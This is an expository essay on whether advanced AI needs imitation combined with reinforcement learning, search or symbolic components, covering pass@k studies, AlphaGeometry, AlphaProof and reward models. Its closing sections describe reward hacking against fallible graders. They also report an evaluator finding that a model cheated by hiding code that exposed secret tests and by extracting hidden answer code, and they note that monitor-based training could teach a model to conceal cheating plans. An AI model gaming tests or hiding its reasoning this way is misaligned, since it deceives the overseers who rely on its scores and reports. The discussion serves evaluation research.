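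Liu and colleagues, as cited by Wen and colleagues, suggest that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow, often training models in a single field and stopping before they had explored much. But more steps on the same problems do not seem to help. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes over the same 7,500 or so problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

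Chen and colleagues have a good explanation for the decline. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the best estimate of p is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or 1 to about 15 decimal places. Making the model better at this problem can't raise pass@256, but it does concentrate the model's probability on fewer approaches, which can make it worse at other problems. Most updates in ordinary RLVR are of this kind, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

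The researchers found that during ordinary training the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests. Their version of RL penalizes wrong answers even when every attempt is wrong, which shifts probability towards approaches the model has not tried.

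Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while standard GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The exam has 30 problems, so these are 16, 19 and 14 problems. The method improved pass@1 slightly less than GRPO did, from 7.4% to 9.9% rather than 10.8%.

This is reasonable evidence that RLVR can extend what a model can solve in practice, but 256 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible for the base model. If the base model had a 0.1% chance of solving the problem on each try, it would still fail all 256 tries 77% of the time. No test can fully distinguish a new ability from one the base model already had but was extremely unlikely to show.

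Other papers reach conflicting conclusions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to borderline problems, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces the rare correct one. Its method preserves those rare solutions but does not find ones the base model lacks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations and concludes that RLVR changes their final answers but not how they represent arithmetic errors. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can add reasoning ability when training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

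### Putting old skills together

RL can give a model a new ability by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. If a task has 20 independent steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, the model completes the task about once in a million tries. Its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, is only about 0.02%. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. Most paid work consists of long tasks, so such gains matter more for HLMI than whether a model gains a completely new way to solve a short problem.

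The model still has to learn to connect the steps, and the evidence on whether RL can teach this is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that needed two skills together. The models often did well on each skill, but the training did not reliably improve their results on the combined problems. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

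*Select and Improve* (2026) tested what a model needs to have seen before RL. It first trained models on worked examples of short algebra problems, then used RL on chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next. RL substantially improved performance on these longer chains if the worked examples included some two-part chains. If they included no chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the individual parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study in which RL taught a model to combine skills it already had.

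*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a compatible result using artificial reasoning problems, which let the researchers control exactly which operations and contexts appear at each stage of training. A model needed some exposure to rare contexts in pretraining to apply its reasoning in them, but a small amount was enough. For the same amount of computing power, adding a stage of training between pretraining and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems. In these experiments, RL could extend a skill well beyond the examples that imitation had provided, but it worked poorly when there were no examples. Artificial problems are much simpler than real text, though, and a model trained on web text has probably seen at least a few examples of most ways to combine common skills.

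### A model that sets its own problems

RLVR normally uses problems that people have collected. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes this source of human data by having one model both set the problems and solve them. In each problem, the model has to predict a short program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Software runs the code in each proposed problem to confirm that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. Running code can also check the answers, so people don't have to supply the problems or the answers.

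This method is closer to AlphaGo Zero than DeepSeek-R1-Zero is, because the system also generates its own training problems. But it starts from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to read and write code from human examples and uses this knowledge to propose sensible programs and solve the problems. People also invented the programming language and chose the three types of problem. The method therefore reduces the need for human data after pretraining, but it doesn't show whether a system could do without pretraining.

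Practice on programs, like self-play in games, can't teach a model human conventions. It might improve general reasoning, but it can't supply facts such as how a court interprets a contract.

### Is RL necessary if the ability is already there?

If Yue and colleagues are right, imitation may contribute more than RL, but HLMI would arguably still need an algorithmic method as well. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries is of little use unless something can pick out the right answer. A vote among its answers often fails to do so. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. A verifier could pick out the right answer, but trying many answers and checking each one is a form of search, which is an algorithmic method. Search could therefore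 replace some of the RL that developers now use.

Distillation provides a better argument for imitation alone. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by RL and taught another to imitate about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1. The RL-trained model scored 47.0% on the AIME, and the imitating model scored 72.6%. If people had written out their reasoning in the same detail, perhaps imitation could have achieved this without RL. But about 395,000 of the examples were mathematical solutions, averaging about 6,000 tokens each. One person writing one solution a day would need more than 1,000 years. RL and automatic checking produced them with far less human labor. This supports the weak form of the necessity claim, that imitation alone might lead to high-level machine intelligence, but probably later.

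These experiments provide less direct evidence on whether RL could work without imitation, because none of them removed pretraining. Researchers on both sides of the dispute rely on pretraining to produce the first successes, and the controlled studies suggest that RL can fail if earlier training doesn't include at least a few relevant examples. Without pretraining, today's RL methods are therefore unlikely to match a pretrained model at a similar cost, though other methods might.

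If RL could never go beyond the base model, that would be a reason to doubt that combining imitation with algorithmic methods is enough for HLMI, but not that it is necessary. Even then, the limit might be above what HLMI requires, because much ordinary work uses methods that people have already described in writing, though scientific research would be a harder test.

### Are small open models a fair guide?

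Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and there are good reasons to expect larger models to behave differently. Early in the R1 project, DeepSeek tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. RL worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. But it also worked on the smaller Qwen2-Math-7B, so what a model has learned in pretraining probably matters as well as its size.

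The amount of RL differs too. The model made about 460,000 attempts in the 450-step run that Yue and colleagues followed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a much larger base model, made about 5.3 million. Chen and colleagues used one set of school mathematics problems and say that their results may not hold for larger models or more varied training. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training, or agents that act over many turns and respond to feedback, might overcome the limits they found.

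Small models are still a good guide to the mechanism, because the arithmetic of pass@k does not depend on model size and a large model can also lose rare solutions if training keeps rewarding common ones. But results from small models do not reliably indicate how large the effect is in larger models or where the limit lies. A much better test would compare a frontier model with its base model at large k, on long tasks that a program can check and that are too recent to appear in the training data. Outsiders can seldom run this test because most leading developers do not release their base models.

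## Does the algorithmic part have to be explicit symbols?

When a language model learns by RL to solve mathematics problems, the algorithmic method operates during training, and the result is an ordinary neural network. The architecture version of the hypothesis requires an explicit symbolic component that still does part of the reasoning when the machine runs. Many defenders of this claim work on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the approach's roots to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, written before AI was a field.

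### Ways to connect a network to symbols

The computer scientist Henry Kautz drew up a well-known list of six possible connections.

| Connection | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go in and come out, with a network in between | A language model that reads and writes words |
| A symbolic program calls on a network | AlphaGo's tree search |
| A network turns raw data into symbols, and a program reasons about them | A system that lists the objects in a picture, then answers questions by applying rules to the list |
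| A symbolic program produces training data for a network | The chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations |
| Engineers build logical rules into the structure of a network | Logic tensor networks |
| A network contains symbolic reasoning | Networks designed to carry out particular logics |

The first row covers every language model, so on this list the architecture version would be true of nearly any HLMI that uses words. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, more strictly count an approach only if symbolic structures with well-defined semantics take a direct part in learning or inference. In a geometry program, for example, the statement "AB is parallel to CD" has an exact meaning and fixed rules determine what follows from it, whereas the same words in a language model's input come without such rules.

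### Marcus's case for symbols

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI needs symbols because so much useful knowledge is abstract. His simplest example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, such as 0010 and 1010. It learns to copy those perfectly, but when given 1111, it typically outputs 1110.

This happens because each digit has its own connections, and training changes the connections leaving an input in proportion to that input's value. The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, so the connections leaving it never change. The correct answer for the last output has also always been 0. A programmer would write f(x) = x, which would work for odd numbers without any examples of them because the variable x can stand for any number.

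Marcus thinks people also use variables. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-old infants heard syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta" and recognised the same pattern in syllables they had not heard before. But he accepts that operations on variables don't explain how a machine would learn anything, so he wants a hybrid in which symbols represent abstract knowledge and a method such as deep learning (training many-layered networks) does the learning. He is more sure that some hybrid will be needed than that deep learning will remain the part that learns.

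He also argues that a machine needs an explicit model of the world that it updates as events happen. He tested GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with a passage saying that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's. GPT-2 gave their location as "at my mom's house". The answer was a place, as it should have been, but the model had not kept track of where the clothes were.

The binary example explains one kind of network well, but it doesn't generalise well to others. If a network applied the same connections to every digit, its training would include plenty of 1s and it could learn to copy them in any position. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, share most of their parameters across positions in this way. Marcus acknowledges that success depends on such details. He also distinguishes networks that do without symbol manipulation from networks that carry it out internally,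 and he would be happy with the second kind. Success with that kind would vindicate his view of thought, but it would count against the architecture version, which requires a separate, identifiable component. GPT-2's mistakes are also weak evidence, since much larger models now answer questions like these.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) give a more recent version of the case. They list several weaknesses of purely neural systems, including their need for data and their trouble with situations unlike those in training. Perhaps their best point is that a symbolic component can guarantee that a system never produces an output that breaks a given rule, such as a drug dose above the legal limit. A network only assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it may still produce one. Belle and Marcus also explain why logic alone failed. Engineers can rarely write down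 everything that matters in an application, many statements are only probably true, and images have too many possible versions. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

Belle and Marcus conclude that neuro-symbolic AI is "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient. For HLMI, the argument from guarantees is too demanding, because people do their jobs without being able to guarantee their work. The claim is also hard to test, because Belle and Marcus describe a language model that uses a code interpreter as neuro-symbolic. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If it does, they are probably right about HLMI, but for a reason few of their opponents would dispute.

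### A geometry program with a separate reasoner

AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that proves theorems about plane figures, clearly depends on its symbolic component. It consists of a language model and a symbolic deduction engine that take turns (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

To prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, also has two equal angles, the engine starts with the given facts and derives everything it can. Some of its rules are geometric and have the form "if these statements hold, so does this one". Others are algebraic. If a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, then 2b and 2d both equal a + c, so b = d. When the engine runs out of new facts without reaching the goal, the language model adds something to the figure, here the midpoint D of BC. The engine now has two triangles, ABD and ACD, whose sides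 match, and the equal angles follow.

The engine can't produce D on its own because there are infinitely many points it could add. Adding a point like this is called an auxiliary construction, and it is what makes many olympiad problems hard. The network suggests which points are likely to help, and the engine does the deduction.

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so the researchers generated their own. They created nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and let the engine derive what followed. For each conclusion, a program traced which facts the proof had used. For example, the engine might prove that the line HA is perpendicular to BC by using two points, D and E, that aren't needed to state the theorem. In the training example, D and E would then be constructions that the solver has to add. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million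 theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such a construction. They trained a fairly small language model, with 151 million parameters, first on all the proofs and then on those 9 million.

They tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
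| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| The full engine, with geometric and algebraic rules | 14 |
| The engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine with constructions from human-designed rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With the trained network, the engine solved 11 more problems than it did alone. With GPT-4, an OpenAI model that had learned mostly from human text, it solved only one more. AlphaGeometry solved fewer problems, 21, when its network was not trained on the engine's routine deductions, probably because a suggestion's usefulness depends on what the engine can do with it.

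This strongly supports using explicit symbols in geometry, because without the engine, nothing would work out the consequences of the network's suggestions. But it gives little support to imitating people, because the network learned by imitating proofs that an algorithm had produced from random figures. People supplied the rules of deduction and the list of ways to build a figure. They also translated the test problems into the program's language, which could express only about 75% of the IMO's geometry problems.

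Later work suggests that the neural network matters less than it first seemed. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, revisited an older technique that turns a geometry problem into equations about coordinates. They combined it with existing deduction methods and solved 21 of the same 30 problems without a neural network. Adding it to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a program called HAGeo. Adding auxiliary points at random was enough to match a human silver medallist, and with better rules for choosing them, the program solved 28 problems on ordinary processors.

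DeepMind had meanwhile improved its own hybrid. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the new version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. The two teams used different sets of problems, so we can't use these figures to judge which approach is better. But the results show that in a field with exact rules and a good deduction engine, well-chosen symbolic methods can need very little learning.

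### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Most mathematics has no engine that can derive all the useful consequences of a problem in minutes. For algebra and number theory, DeepMind built AlphaProof around the proof assistant Lean. A Lean user states a theorem in a formal language and gives commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A small program at Lean's core then checks the whole proof.

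Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving a theorem as a game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a tactic, and each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. A network of 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's explores the suggestions. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search must prove every part, but only the longest of their proofs counts toward the score. If two parts need three and seven tactics, they score −7 rather than −10. This rewards splitting a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

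AlphaProof used much more human material than AlphaGeometry. Its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library. The next stage, RL, needed a huge supply of problems, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Many of these translations were presumably wrong, but that did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

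For very hard problems, AlphaProof generates many variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying the original again. The table shows how its results on past non-geometry IMO problems improved with more computing power. A TPU is Google's own AI chip.

| Average computing power per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% |
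| 50 TPU-days of training on variations | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variations | 58.3% |

The result in the last row took 360,000 times as much computing power as the one in the first. With that much computing power, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated five of the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, including the contest's hardest, after training for two to three days on variations of each one. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

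AlphaProof is one of the best examples of the hypothesis. It learned from people, improved by RL against a verifier, and relied on explicit rules and search while it ran. The verifier, Lean, checks the finished proof, but it also computes what remains to be proved after every tactic, and some tactics do substantial reasoning, such as solving a set of linear inequalities. But in 2024 nobody could say whether the explicit machinery was essential for problems as hard as the ones it solved or just the first thing that worked.

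### Gold medals without a prover

A year later, at the 2025 IMO, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached the gold-medal standard while working entirely in natural language. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), each solved five of the six problems for full credit. Hubert and colleagues had written that the IMO remained out of reach for language models, but that was no longer true when their paper appeared in November.

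This is the best evidence against the architecture version. If explicit symbols were needed anywhere, we would expect to need them for olympiad proofs, where a single false step can ruin the argument. Two general-purpose networks did better than a system designed around a formal prover, and nobody had to translate the problems for them. The comparison is imperfect because the contests had different problems and the networks were a year newer. The companies also haven't published all their training details, so formal tools may have helped produce the training data. Even then, symbols would have been part of the training, not part of the models themselves.

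By autumn 2026, language models had moved well beyond school contests. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). They include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, both famous subjects of research. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

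### Finding an answer and checking it

Both sides can cite these manuscripts as evidence. A supporter of neuro-symbolic AI can point to the Lean proofs, and a sceptic can reply that a neural network wrote them. To decide who is right, we need to know what the symbols were used for.

AlphaGeometry uses its engine to find the proof, since the engine produces the chain of deductions. A mathematician who writes out a finished proof in Lean is using symbols only to check it. AlphaProof uses Lean both to find proofs and to check them, because Lean's response to each tactic determines where the search goes next. A language model that drafts a Lean proof, reads the error messages and tries again is also partly using Lean to find the proof. We therefore can't tell from a Lean proof alone how a model arrived at its result.

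Checking is valuable even if it doesn't make the model more ingenious. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs of difficult theorems and ten are correct. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and mistakenly accepts 1% of the others will approve about 20, about half of them wrong. A formal checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so the ten it accepts can be trusted, and other results can build on them. This matters more as models produce more than people can read.

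The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, the program may correctly prove something trivial. Such a mistake is harmless in AlphaProof's training but serious in research, and only a person or a model that understands the intended conjecture can catch it.

Only symbols that help find the answer support the architecture version of the hypothesis as its defenders usually mean it. A checker that marks answers during training is the verifier that the training version already includes, and one that examines finished work doesn't change how the system produces it. The 2025 olympiad results suggest that networks can find many answers without the help of symbols.

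### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with another kind of algorithmic method, program synthesis. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly shows a language model some of the better programs found so far, and the model proposes a change. The scoring program runs each new version, and a database stores it with its score. Good versions are more likely to serve as examples in later rounds, but the database also keeps a variety of approaches so that the search doesn't narrow to one too early.

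One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers when the entries are complex numbers. The school method needs 4³, or 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7², or 49.

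The language model was trained on human code, so its proposals usually run and are sometimes good, whereas random changes to a program would nearly always break it. The model doesn't have to identify its good proposals, because the scoring program evaluates them. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so everything the system learns about the problem accumulates in the database as readable code.

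This does combine imitation with algorithmic search, but it fits the architecture version only loosely, because the scoring program runs the code and measures the result without reasoning about matrices. The method also works only if someone can write the scoring program, and nobody can write one for a sales plan or a history book.

### Is a harness a symbolic component?

The software around ordinary language models raises the same difficulty over what to count. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out how each one works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, but the highest score by a leading model was 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

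In September the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software around the model), which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text available to it at any moment). Changing the harness therefore raised the score by 37 points.

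Without the second harness, the model seems to lose memory rather than the ability to draw conclusions. A long series of experiments produces more text than a model can use well, and software that keeps the right parts in view helps it remember what it has tried. The model can do worse without this help even if the software does none of the reasoning.

Context management probably doesn't meet the stricter standard of Mättas and colleagues. It follows explicit rules about which text to keep, but those rules don't determine what the text means or what follows from it. A harness that ran a logic solver on the model's notes could meet it. The ARC-AGI-3 result is better evidence for the broader claim that ordinary software can greatly increase what a trained network achieves. The advantage of a particular harness might not last, because developers could train future models to manage their own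 notes.

### Networks that learn to look ahead

A deeper objection to the architecture version is that a network may learn an algorithm on its own. The algorithmic part of HLMI could then exist without being explicit.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in the network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by self-play. They ran the network without any search. While it was choosing a move, they replaced its internal signals for one square with signals from a slightly different position and measured how much worse its choice became. In many puzzles, some of the most important signals belonged to the square that the player would move to on the following turn. They also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal signals, and it predicted that later move with 92% accuracy in positions with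 one clear line of best play.

So the network seems to compute at least some future moves before selecting the present one, although nobody programmed it to. That weakens the argument that planning requires a separately programmed planner. But the evidence covers look-ahead of only a few moves, in positions chosen to make it easy to detect. A network's fixed number of layers also limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in a single pass. Explicit search has no such limit, which may partly explain why AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search than without it.

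Language models can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. A model that produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs its network 10,000 times, and each run can use what the earlier ones wrote. It can try an approach, notice a contradiction and go back, much as a search program does. This is presumably how the 2025 olympiad models managed long arguments. The written steps are symbols, and Marcus could fairly say that the models improved by using them. But no fixed rule determines which step may follow which, so the reasoning has neither the guarantees nor the separate machinery that neuro-symbolic researchers want.

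### Does hand-built structure always lose?

The other common objection is Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. If he is right, a hand-written reasoning component may help for a few years and then limit the system.

Marcus replies that Sutton's examples are closed problems such as games and speech recognition, where success is easy to define. He doubts that computation alone will produce common sense, which is open-ended. This reply was more persuasive in 2020, when the best language models failed simple tests such as keeping track of someone's laundry. His case is stronger with AlphaGo, which he counts as a hybrid because its tree search is a symbolic algorithm and the networks play worse without it. But search is also one of the two general methods that Sutton recommends, so both can cite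 AlphaGo. Sutton's lesson therefore counts against only those symbolic methods that depend on people writing down what they know.

In geometry, AlphaGeometry's learned constructions beat human-designed ones by 25 problems to 18, as Sutton would expect. HAGeo then solved 28 with better human-designed rules of thumb, so hand-built knowledge could still do better. But HAGeo only does geometry, while the language models that won gold in 2025 had no component made for geometry and also solved problems in several other fields. HLMI needs that breadth, so the language models' success matters more for it.

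Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, replies that symbolic systems need not be built by hand. An algorithm could use raw data to build a giant network of explicit variables connected by probabilities. Such a system would be consistent with Sutton's lesson, because it would improve with more data and computing power. Byrnes suspects that the human neocortex does something similar.

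This answers the objection in principle, but no system of that kind yet competes with large language models on general work. Researchers have tried for decades to learn explicit models from data, but the number of possible structures grows so quickly with the number of variables that the search soon takes a great deal of computation. Language models may change this by proposing likely structures, as AlphaEvolve's model proposes likely programs. A machine that wrote and revised its own explicit model of the world would satisfy both Marcus and the architecture version, without people having to write the rules.

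## Does the combination work where no program can check the result?

AlphaProof had a proof checker, AlphaGo had the rules of Go, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had an answer key. Much of the work HLMI would have to do has no comparable check. A manager who reorganises a sales team finds out slowly whether it helped. A scientist may wait years to learn whether a line of research was worthwhile, and two competent architects may never agree on which plan is better.

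This is the hardest test of the training version of the hypothesis, which says that machines will reach HLMI by optimising against outcomes. Outcomes here are slow to arrive, and the effect of a decision is also hard to separate from luck. A model training on mathematics can attempt the same problem 16 times and compare the results, but a company can't launch the same product 16 times under the same conditions. Suppose one way of planning a launch succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. A company would need about 1,560 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At one launch a month, all 3,120 would take 260 years.

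If RL helps only where a program can check the answer, a combined system might be excellent at mathematics but mediocre at managing people, and would not meet any of the usual definitions of HLMI. Developers therefore use substitutes for such a program.

### Reward models, rubrics and model graders

One common substitute is a reward model. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A network then learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

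1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of one point means 73% of people should prefer A, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training maximises the total log-probability of the choices people made, as in behaviour cloning, but with verdicts in place of moves. The developers then run RL with r as the reward, so the system learns both its starting behaviour and its goal by imitating people.

The combination can still improve on plain imitation when no program can check the result, because people often recognise good work that they could not have produced. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi, Abram says that a model that only predicts text can at best match what people can write in large quantities. Adding a reward model trained on people's ratings raises that limit to people's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. The limit is lower in practice, because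 the reward model learns that ability imperfectly and the raters often work in a hurry. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

A rubric is a written list of criteria. For a market analysis, it might give three points for estimating demand from more than one source, two for considering how competitors would respond, and one for a clear recommendation. The reward is the share of points earned. Each criterion is narrower than "is this good?", so graders should agree more often, and a program can check some criteria, such as a word limit. But the criteria come from experts' ideas of good work, or from a language model trained on text about those ideas. An answer gets no credit for merits that the rubric's writer did not foresee, and it may earn full marks by mentioning everything on the list, even if the reasoning is shallow.

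Developers can also ask a language model to grade the answers, with or without a rubric. This is much cheaper than hiring people, and the model can grade any number of answers. Its standards still come mostly from human writing and human ratings. If the grader is a copy of the model it grades, it is also likely to share that model's blind spots and approve the mistakes they cause.

With any of these substitutes, RL optimises predicted approval as a proxy for outcomes. Silver and Sutton's objection to learning from experts' scores applies here, but matters less for HLMI than for superintelligence, because a machine that ran a team the way experienced managers think best would probably be good enough for HLMI in the 2021 sense. The more immediate difficulty is that graders make mistakes, and RL rewards outputs that exploit them.

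### How optimisation finds a grader's mistakes

A hypothetical model writes three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 89.9% and have a true quality of 0.4. Good answers make up 10% and have a true quality of 0.8. The remaining 0.1% contain a trick, such as invented citations in a convincing format, and the grader gives them a perfect score of 1 although they are worthless. It scores all the other answers correctly. The table shows the results of the piKL formula when the grader's score is used as the value and λ is again the penalty for moving away from the original policy.

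| λ | Answers that use the trick | Average score from the grader | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 35% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.03 | 89% | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Moderate optimisation against this grader is worthwhile, because it mostly makes good answers more common, but stronger optimisation ruins the model. The grader's score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving. Knowing that the grader had been right about 99.9% of the original answers would not help much, because training changes which answers it has to judge.

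Researchers call this reward hacking. The penalty that kept Diplomacy programs close to human conventions also limits reward hacking, but it limits genuine gains too. Choosing the best λ requires an independent measure of quality. Developers can have people inspect new answers, correct the grader and train again, but this takes skilled labour, and the tricks that people miss are the most likely to remain.

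### Cheating on tests that a program marks

A program that checks answers can also have flaws. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models a set of software tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the more than 100 tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, and the horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time.

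GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended on how METR scored these attempts.

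| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same behaviour. METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure. Transformer notes that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

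The result doesn't prove that RL taught the model to cheat, because METR measured the cheating after training. METR also points out that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But RL against a checker with similar bugs would have rewarded this behaviour. The result also shows that checkable and uncheckable work are harder to separate than they seem. Software tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, and people still had to decide which solutions broke the rules.

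METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. If developers penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Using a monitor to grade the model during training can therefore make the monitor worse at detecting cheating.

### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no program can mark. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use,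 computing power for experiments and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, supply things like passwords, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Of the researchers' collaborators who answered a survey question on this, nine of 11 had expected the agents to do worse and get stuck in a loop of errors.

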